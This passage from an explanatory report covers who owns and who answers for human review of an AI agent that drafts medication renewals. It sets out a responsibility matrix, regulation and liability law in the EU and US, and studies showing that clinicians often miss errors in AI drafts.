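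The AMA has a stake in the outcome, and Vaidya describes it as doubling down on the central role of physicians. That is no reason to reject the questions, but a pharmacist may be better suited than a physician to own some parts of a renewal.

Earlier AMA guidance shows that accountability can sit far from the work. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes three tiers: executive leaders, advisory councils that examine the technology, and front-line staff in each specialty. It lists eight executives who often take part, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel, each of whom should delegate to trusted people in their own area. Ownership can easily get lost as work is delegated. None of the eight executives will read a draft that arrives at 5:50 in the evening, so the chief medical officer has to delegate to the clinic's medical director,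 who has to put a particular physician on the rota for that evening.

### What an owner needs

The person named as owner of a review step must also be able to carry it out. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* (Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, 2026) argues that clinicians can protect patients only if four conditions are met. As Duke Health's *Comment* explains them, reviewers must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) calls these conditions epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness.

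Suppose a duty physician reviews the agent's lisinopril drafts, but nobody has told her that the agent sees results only from the clinic's own laboratory. A draft reads "no high potassium on record". She takes this to mean that the patient's potassium is normal, but a hospital across town may have run the test. She has read the draft carefully and would have rejected it if she had known that the agent could not see outside results.

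Or suppose she knows the agent well, but the clinic expects her to review 80 drafts a day and gives her an hour, or 45 seconds per draft. If she needs four minutes per draft to open the record, check the date and source of the potassium result, and read the patient's answers, the clinic has assigned her 5 hours and 20 minutes of work. The term "cognitive space" suggests that how her time is divided also matters. She would have little chance to think if her hour were made up of 12 five-minute gaps between patients.

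Authority is hard to judge from a job description. A clinic may let its pharmacist reject the agent's drafts, but if a manager questions every rejection, the pharmacist will soon reject fewer. The medical director would learn more from what happened after the last ten rejections than from the policy. But the owner of a review step does not always need the final word. A pharmacist who can hold an order and reach a physician within ten minutes can still protect the patient.

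The fourth condition depends partly on software. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that when AI writes computer code, a review can record a rejection while the system remains free to go ahead. The decision has to be connected to something that enforces it. In a renewal service, the physician's "reject" button might add a note to the record while a separate program still sends every order in the queue. The clinic can check this before launch by rejecting a dummy order and asking the pharmacy whether it arrived. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, states that people who supervise systems classed as high-risk under the European Union's AI law must have the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate them.

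*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into a check on one reviewer and one assignment. It defines oversight asymmetry as a situation where a practitioner has to verify an AI's output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. The result can vary by assignment, so the same physician might be a real owner of the review for lisinopril but an owner in name only for a cancer drug she has never prescribed. The paper also treats a reviewer who can't make the final decision as part of a sound arrangement if the reviewer has a working route to someone who can.

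The concept of an owner on paper comes from public discussions on Reddit. Atiku and colleagues analyzed 64 threads with 2,848 comments, mostly about discharging patients from hospital. Only four of the main threads dealt with AI documentation, and the researchers did not observe any AI in use. The study cannot show how common owners on paper are, but checking for them takes a clinic very little effort.

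Having a reviewer who owns a step only on paper may be worse than having a vacancy. Managers can see a vacancy on the rota, but they have no reason to look further when the rota has a name and each record has a signature. If a patient is harmed, colleagues may blame the person who signed, regardless of who is eventually found legally responsible.

### A responsibility matrix for renewals

A responsibility matrix, or RACI chart, is a table that shows who does each piece of work (responsible), who answers for it (accountable), who is consulted and who is informed. The version below covers a clinic whose agent prepares lisinopril renewals for a physician to approve.

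| Review | Does it | Deputy | Answers for it | Consulted | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle ambiguous matches | Records clerk | Second clerk | Records manager | Patient, to confirm identity | Duty physician, if the agent has already used a wrong record |
| 2. Check a weekly sample of records for missing results | Clinic pharmacist | Pharmacist at a partner clinic | Lead pharmacist | Laboratory | Duty physician and clinical safety officer |
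| 3. Approve any advice before the patient sees it | Triage nurse | Second nurse on the shift | Nursing lead | Duty physician | Patient |
| 4. Decide on each draft | Duty physician | Second physician on the rota | Medical director | Clinic pharmacist, about interactions | Patient and original prescriber |
| 5. Compare approved orders with those the pharmacy received | Pharmacy technician | Clinic pharmacist | Lead pharmacist | Dispensing pharmacy | Duty physician, if they differ |

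The person in the "does it" column owns the review, and the person in the "answers for it" column makes sure the owner can do it. A duty physician cannot give herself more time or connect the agent to another laboratory, but the medical director can pay for a second physician, reduce the number of drafts or refuse to run the service. The physician still answers professionally for her decision about each patient, while the medical director answers for whether anyone in the physician's position could make that decision properly.

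Each "answers for it" cell in the matrix should contain only one name. If it contains "governance committee", every member can reasonably expect another member to act. The other columns can hold more names, but the owner has to wait for the people she consults, so the matrix should limit when she consults them and how long she waits. Informing people causes no delay, but a clinical safety officer who receives 80 notices a day will stop reading them.

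The duplicate record shows how the rows of the matrix work together. Two records share the patient's name and date of birth, so the clerk phones her, asks where she had her last blood test, and links the request to the right record. If the clerk misses the duplicate, the physician at step 4 may approve a draft that is consistent with the wrong record. On Thursday, the pharmacist's sample happens to include the case. She finds no recent potassium result, calls the laboratory, and learns that the other record contains a high one. She tells the duty physician, who phones the patient that day, and the clinical safety officer, who looks for other patients with duplicate records. If the matrix had listed only the safety officer, the clinic might have fixed the software before anyone called the patient.

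Step 5 has its own row because the physician, whose approval at step 4 releases the order, does not know what reached the pharmacy. Each day the technician compares the orders she approved with those the pharmacy received, and finds any that failed to transmit or that arrived with the wrong quantity, such as 90 tablets instead of 30.

The original prescriber is in the "told" column because she may have been planning to change the drug. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to find out who remains answerable for an important AI-assisted decision and ask a person to reconsider it, so the patient is in that column too. The message about a declined renewal should therefore include a clinician's name and a phone number that someone answers.

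### Deputies, nights and handovers

The matrix lists roles, so the rota has to name a person for each role for every hour the agent runs. A deputy needs the same training and access as the owner, including a working login. The clinic should also define when the deputy steps in, using a condition the software can measure, such as a draft having been open for four working hours. "When the physician is unavailable" is too vague because staff may not notice that she is unavailable.

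Renewals are easier to handle at night than most clinical work because most patients ask before their tablets run out. The agent can take requests at any hour and hold the drafts until morning. Long weekends need more care because a request that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday waits 86 hours if the next physician starts at 8 a.m. on Tuesday. The agent should ask how many tablets are left, and a patient with two days' supply has to reach a person sooner.

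Some of the patient's answers at step 3 cannot wait either. If she reports at 11 p.m. that she has fainted twice, a clinician has to hear about it that night. Many clinics would send the call to a general on-call service, whose staff have the authority to act but may never have heard of the agent, so they lack the first of the four conditions. A one-page briefing would help, as would having the on-call clinician handle only the urgent symptom and leave the renewal to the duty physician. If the clinic cannot arrange this, it can turn the agent off at night and show patients the usual emergency number.

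Handovers create gaps even when every shift has an owner. At 6 p.m. the duty physician may leave nine open drafts, including one that depends on a potassium result she requested by phone. If the result comes back under her name at 7 p.m., nobody may see it until she returns. It is safer for the outgoing physician to remain responsible for each open case until a colleague accepts it, and the software can prevent the shift from being closed while any case has no owner. The outgoing physician should also tell her colleague about the state of the service, for instance that somebody paused the agent at 3 p.m. because laboratory results had stopped arriving. The agent could draft the handover list, but the outgoing physician should check it against the queue, because the agent may omit a case that it has misfiled.

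### The burden on the front line

Some critics think health care already asks too much of the clinicians who sign off on AI outputs. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve these outputs before use. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review every recommendation and use it safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) calls such review more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning what the AI produces. A matrix that names an owner for each review step could make this worse by giving busy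 staff another duty and recording their failures to carry it out.

The criticism is strongest against a clinic that makes the duty physician responsible for every review step. She sees one patient at a time and cannot inspect the training data, test an update or detect a decline in performance across thousands of cases. If the agent declines renewals more often for patients who use an interpreter, each refusal may look reasonable to her, and only someone who examines all of them together will find the pattern. Dividing the review steps gives that work to the safety officer, the developer and the committee, while front-line staff keep the individual cases, the escalations and the right to pause the agent.

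Dividing up the review work helps only if the clinic also sets aside time for it. Atiku and colleagues suggest, from workload complaints and a few predictions on Reddit, that employers may fill the time they expect AI to save with extra work while staff still have to check its output. The evidence is thin, but a clinic can guard against this with little effort by measuring how long reviews take before it books more patients.

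The matrix adds little bureaucracy, because filling in its five rows takes an afternoon and most of the time after that goes to reviewing. For an agent that renews only hay fever tablets, one owner and one deputy during office hours would probably be enough, with the agent unavailable at other times, whereas deputies and night cover for every step would be excessive. For lisinopril, the clinic may find from the matrix that it cannot staff the service it planned. A physician who has one hour a day and spends four minutes on each draft can review 15 renewals, so the clinic can either start with 15 a day or find her more time.

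## Who answers in law for a decision that a person approved?

A clinic can write in its matrix that the medical director answers for the review of lisinopril drafts, but regulators and courts do not have to follow it. Most regulations let the clinic or the developer choose the reviewer. England's NHS clinical safety standards require a named safety officer for the software but not a named reviewer for each case. A few US state laws require a licensed person to review certain outputs. If an approved renewal harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays, mostly under the ordinary law of negligence.

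### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the company that develops a high-risk system and on the organization that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 14 is mainly about design and requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to stay aware of.

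Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Medicine has no equivalent rule, so a renewal agent that sends orders without prior approval could comply in principle, as long as people can supervise and stop it.

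Article 26 requires the clinic to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. These duties resemble the four conditions for ownership, although the article does not include time. The clinic must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The clinic remains free to organize its own staff, so it can choose a pharmacist or a physician to review lisinopril drafts.

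Neither article applies yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act itself and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* states that the 2028 date covers medical devices, 12 months after their original deadline.

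A renewal agent would probably come under the 2028 date, because software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device in the EU. The Act itself lists emergency triage systems, which come under the 2027 date. An agent already on the market when its date arrives is covered only if its design later changes significantly, which may happen soon if the software is updated often.

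### The FDA's line between advice and a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not name a reviewer either. Its rules determine whether software is a medical device, and the answer depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

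1. It does not analyze medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth criterion, which refers to what the software is *intended* to enable. A tool that shows a physician a draft renewal, the dated potassium result and the guideline behind it might meet all four criteria. An agent that sends the order itself would fail the third criterion, because exempt software only advises. The questions to the patient are also a difficulty, because decision support for patients and caregivers is generally "device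 territory", according to the training organization CITI Program.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, under which software that gave one specific recommendation generally counted as a device. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. A draft that reads "renew" is a single recommendation, so the change could matter to a renewal service. But the statute has not changed, and the FDA could tighten its enforcement again. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) find it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether AI-enabled devices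 need a new framework.

Because the fourth criterion concerns intended use, software can meet it even when the physician's review fails in practice. A physician with 45 seconds per draft may rely almost entirely on the agent, yet the software may stay outside the device rules because it displays its sources. Patients would then have little protection from the physician's review and none from an FDA review of the product.

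### State laws that require a licensed reviewer

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether it is, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

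Other states have written similar duties for other outputs.

| State law | Output | Who must review it | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | An insurer's denial on grounds of medical necessity | The insurer's medical director, who must use independent judgment | July 2026 |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | Records created with AI that a practitioner uses for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner who uses the AI | September 2025 |
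| Illinois, House Bill 1806 | AI-generated therapy recommendations and treatment plans | The licensed mental health professional | August 2025 |

The Texas and Illinois laws are more relevant to a renewal service than the insurance laws are, because they apply to clinicians who treat patients. California still lets an insurer's software approve a request without a person, which is reasonable for insurance because the main danger to the patient is a wrong refusal. A clinic that applied the same rule to lisinopril renewals would have a person review refusals but let the agent approve renewals alone, although a wrong approval may do more harm than a wrong refusal.

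None of the four laws sets a minimum time for a review, so a medical director could sign each denial after a few seconds. Arizona gives patients a stronger basis for challenging a denial, because it requires the director to use independent judgment and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

Policy on AI in coverage decisions is still in dispute. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy against replacing physician review with AI in these decisions (TechTarget, *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*). Medicare has a pilot program that explores AI for prior authorization, and Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll it back. On prescribing, a resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 called for model legislation to bar AI from substituting for a physician. Utah, by contrast, waived some of its rules for the Doctronic pilot.

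### What negligence asks of a reviewer

In a US negligence claim, a patient must show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable professional in the same situation, and injured her as a result. When a physician has approved an AI's draft, the duty is rarely in doubt, so the dispute is about what a reasonable physician would have checked and whether checking would have prevented the harm.

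Suppose a physician approves the agent's draft for a patient on lisinopril, and the patient then develops a dangerous heart rhythm because of high potassium. If the draft showed a potassium result dated 14 months earlier, a court could well find the physician negligent for not ordering a new test.

The case is harder if the agent opened the patient's old duplicate record and the draft read "potassium normal". Expert witnesses might disagree about whether a reasonable physician would have checked the record herself. The clinic's allowance of 45 seconds per draft is unlikely to excuse the physician who approved it, because the standard of care describes what the patient should receive. The short allowance could support a separate claim against the clinic for running an unsafe system, and an employer is usually also liable for its employees' negligence.

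If the high result was held at a hospital and nobody at the clinic could see it, opening the record would have made no difference. The claim against the physician would probably fail, unless a reasonable physician would have ordered a new test anyway.

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI, which would affect what counts as reasonable practice. A physician might then have to explain why she did not use an agent that would have noticed the missing test.

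Assigning liability depends on showing what the agent read and who acted on it. Yesil (2026), in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits*, notes that clinical AI tools often query health records through shared accounts, so the logs do not identify the individual user. A clinic with such logs may be unable to tell the agent's errors from the physician's. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be too short for a claim that a patient files two years later.

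### The liability sink

Lawton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that the usual design of clinical AI steers blame toward the clinician. A clinician with the final say can draw liability away from everyone else, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip.

The argument starts from the usual arrangement, in which the software recommends and the clinician decides. The law treats the decision as the clinician's, even if the fault began in data or a model that she could not inspect. To sue the developer, the patient must show what was wrong with the software, which is expensive and technical. The clinician is easier to sue because the patient need only show that a reasonable professional would have acted differently, which is a familiar question in law. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had earlier used the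 term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator barely controlled.

According to Bettelheim, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A review step can therefore protect a developer from liability even if the reviewer catches no errors.

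Some clinicians who approve bad drafts deserve the blame, and negligence law in principle protects those who could not reasonably have known about a fault. But a physician may spend two years defending a claim before a court accepts that she could not have known a result was missing, or her insurer may settle the claim to save money. So few courts have decided cases about clinical AI that nobody can say how often clinicians have paid claims over hidden faults.

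### What mock jurors decided

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose of a drug and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants judged whether the physician's decision had been reasonable.

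When the AI recommended the standard dose, mock jurors judged physicians who accepted the advice as more reasonable than those who rejected it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, physicians who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar protection. The jurors gave weight to agreement with the AI as well as to what other physicians do.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

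| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it, radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist benefited little, if at all, when the AI had made the same mistake. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overriding an AI that turned out to be right. In the brain-bleed case, they were more lenient if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms, presumably because ignoring an alarm seemed more sensible when many were wrong.

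Both studies are limited as evidence about trials because participants read a short description alone, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. Most real malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The findings are better evidence of what a worried physician might expect than of what a court would do.

Those expectations can still affect a review. If the agent recommends declining a lisinopril renewal because of a borderline potassium result, and the physician renews it anyway, the record will show that she overrode a warning. She may therefore decide that agreeing with the agent is safer for her, even when she thinks it is wrong. A clinic could reduce this pressure by recording how often the agent's warnings prove unnecessary and giving her a place to write her reasons.

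### The AMA's division of responsibility

The AMA's liability framework, released on October 29, 2026, gives physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Its main argument is that physicians cannot be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the development and deployment is outside their control. Yesil adds that, under the framework, human oversight cannot compensate for poor design or missing evidence. A developer could not then defend a renewal agent that misses laboratory results just by pointing out that a physician signs each draft.

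Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A clinic that has agreed to indemnify its vendor may have to pay for a fault in the vendor's software, whatever a court decides about who caused the harm.

In November the AMA turned to legislation, as Bettelheim describes. Its policy would divide the burden as follows:

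- **Developers** would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- **Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors** would be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular AI product.
- **Physicians** would be protected when AI injures a patient even though they used the tool as intended.

In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles the lisinopril case, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results and the physician cannot verify the inputs. If the clinic requires its physicians to use the agent, the AMA would hold the developer, and possibly the clinic, liable for the missing result.

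Much would depend on the words "as intended". A developer's instructions could require the physician to verify every laboratory result before approving a draft. A physician who skipped that step, perhaps because the clinic gave her no time for it, would not have used the tool as intended and might lose her protection. A law based on the AMA's policy would need to limit such instructions to checks that a reviewer can carry out.

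The AMA's proposals, which would reduce physicians' risk, are not law. A physician who approves a harmful renewal in December 2026 is still subject to her state's ordinary malpractice rules.

### Other ways to divide it

Hospitals agree with the AMA more readily about developers' responsibilities than about their own. Bettelheim reports that they generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, because hospitals find the inner workings hard to inspect. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If hospitals and AdvaMed both got what they want, it is unclear who would notice that a renewal agent had started to miss results.

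Some would leave more of the responsibility with the physician. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that one speaker called physicians who use AI "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" but also wanted mandatory transparency from developers. Leaving responsibility with the physician helps patients know whom to hold responsible. It is less fair when the physician cannot see a fault in the AI, and she can do little to make the developer fix it.

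Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would put the main burden on hospitals through enterprise liability, which would make a hospital broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system. One reason is that an AI tool's performance can vary from place to place, and the hospital can adapt and monitor it locally. If a developer keeps secret the information a hospital needs for this work, Price and Cohen would move liability to the developer. The proposal has practical appeal for a renewal agent because the clinic decides how many drafts a physician reviews and which laboratories the agent can reach, while the developer knows how the agent fails.

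Dividing liability among several parties can also leave the patient worse off. Cohen, quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble proving that a product's design was at fault, or even that the AI caused the outcome. The parties may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted the liability elsewhere. Under the AMA's proposal, an injured patient could lose a relatively simple claim against her physician and be left with a difficult one against a software company. Protecting physicians from liability would be easier to defend if patients could also get compensation more easily from the developer or the clinic.

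The EU has moved some way in that direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove one, but the patient must still show that a defect was likely.

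US clinics have to rely more on their contracts. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, from NSO, a malpractice insurance program for nurses, advises buyers to negotiate for indemnification by the developer, adequate developer insurance, information that helps with monitoring, and an exemption from the disclaimers in the terms of use. It also lists the chance that a clinician will catch an error as a factor in a tool's liability risk. A clinic that relies on its reviewers to lower that risk therefore needs to know how many errors they catch.

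## Do human reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

Reviewers miss many of the agent's mistakes. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained wrong facts or harmful omissions. The physicians edited each draft until they were ready to "send" it. On average, a physician missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Across all 20 physicians, about 53 of the 80 faulty drafts would have reached patients uncorrected.

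Between 13 and 15 of the physicians missed each error, epocrates reports, so the average does not come from one unusually obscure mistake. Afterward, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A clinic would learn little about how well its reviewers check the agent by asking them whether they trust it.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

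Biro and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show how far the drafts caused the errors. Randomized trials come closer to showing this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes one with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

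Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the comparison group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a university talk, describes the 14 points as a drop relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group also had ChatGPT's advice. The trial shows that physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they do worse than with no advice.

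*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study in which thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only some. When the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of cases with the suggestion visible and 38.8% with it hidden. Doctors and AI evidently make many of the same mistakes independently, so treating every match as the AI's influence would exaggerate that influence. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

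The largest effect comes from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
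|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A clinic that has its most junior doctor review drafts because the work looks routine would be giving the job to the person most likely to follow the agent.

Nurses may review drafts too. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports on 59 nurses and 9 physicians recruited through an online panel that did not verify their credentials. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations on average, so some apparently noticed a problem and approved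 anyway.

Evidence from actual care is scarcer and a little more encouraging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Why reviewers miss errors

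Automation bias is closely related to complacency. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes how Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished the two in a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military. Complacency is a general reliance on the machine, while automation bias is adopting its advice without independently verifying it. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people allocate attention. A physician with forty drafts to review and patients waiting looks where she expects errors, and she has no reason to expect one in a draft that reads "renew, potassium normal".

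This problem is worse when errors are rare. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that an AI's high accuracy can make people more likely to accept its errors without noticing them. If a renewal agent errs once in 200 drafts and a physician reviews 15 a day, she sees one error about every 13 working days. Errors were far more common in the experiments: 22% of drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, half of the altered recommendations in Pakistan, and 11 of 21 in the study of nurses. Reviewers whose agent rarely errs may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did. But participants knew that no patient would be harmed, and some may check more carefully at work.

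Checking an AI's output also takes effort, and so does disagreeing with it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to verify. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI flagged it as probable cancer. To override the flag, the specialist must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. In the renewal service, approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it may require a phone call and a note.

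Workload matters because careful review uses up much of the time that drafts are supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU answered about 20 seconds faster with drafts. Dartmouth researchers found in 2026 that editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply (C4TBH, *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts, with inconsistent time savings. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer. If a clinic cuts staff because it expects large time savings, those savings will probably come from reviewers checking less.

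It is still unclear how much a reviewer's catch rate falls when she has less time. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case, the same limit as the duty physician in the earlier example, and gave the other group no fixed limit. But the groups also saw different cases, so the researchers did not attribute any difference between them to the time limit.

A draft can also change what the reviewer looks for. A physician who writes a renewal herself has to work out what she needs to know, and will probably look for the potassium result, but when she reads a finished draft, she tends to ask whether anything in it is wrong. That check works for a strange dose but poorly for a missing question about salt substitutes, because the omission doesn't make anything in the draft false. In the Dartmouth study, drafts often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions, and proofreading would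 miss that kind of fault.

### Drug alerts, an older parallel

Prescribing software has long interrupted doctors with warnings about interactions, allergies and doses. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, one review found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Unlike in draft review, the software raises the objection and the human dismisses it, but in both cases a busy person responds to a long series of prompts that mostly need no action.

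In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own record system with a commercial one from Epic. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the switch with the six months after. Clinicians' acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%. An alert counted as accepted if the clinician canceled the new order or stopped the interacting drug.

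The old system blocked the most dangerous drug combinations outright, so its 100% acceptance rate doesn't measure doctors' attention. Medium-severity alerts make a fairer comparison because doctors could override them in both systems. Acceptance of these alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system also used a much longer list of interactions, many of them minor, but acceptance fell for identical drug pairs too. For citalopram (a common antidepressant) and omeprazole (a stomach drug), it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

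Wright and colleagues think the design of the workflow mattered more than alert fatigue. The old system showed each alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, required a separate response, and treated severe and mild interactions very differently. The new one showed all the alerts together when the doctor was about to sign, and a single click could dismiss them all. Interruptions also rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and in March 2016 the hospital tested the effect of alert fatigue by hiding the least severe alerts. This halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%.

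Some overrides were surely right, since a doctor can often prescribe two interacting drugs and monitor the patient. The study did not measure harm. Still, a renewal service can easily repeat the design. If the agent prepares forty orders and the physician sees every warning at the end, beside one "approve all" button, she is in much the same position as the doctors in Boston. Reducing the number of drafts would help somewhat, but the clinic might gain more by blocking approval when a lisinopril patient has no recent potassium result. The physician would then have to order the test or record why she is going ahead without it.

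### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a draft steers the reviewer, she could decide first and read the draft afterward. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared deciding first with using the AI first in a randomized trial of 70 US physicians and a customized version of GPT-4. Physicians who gave their own answers before seeing the AI's scored 82%, those who could use the AI from the start scored 85%, and those with ordinary resources scored 75%. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, although the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

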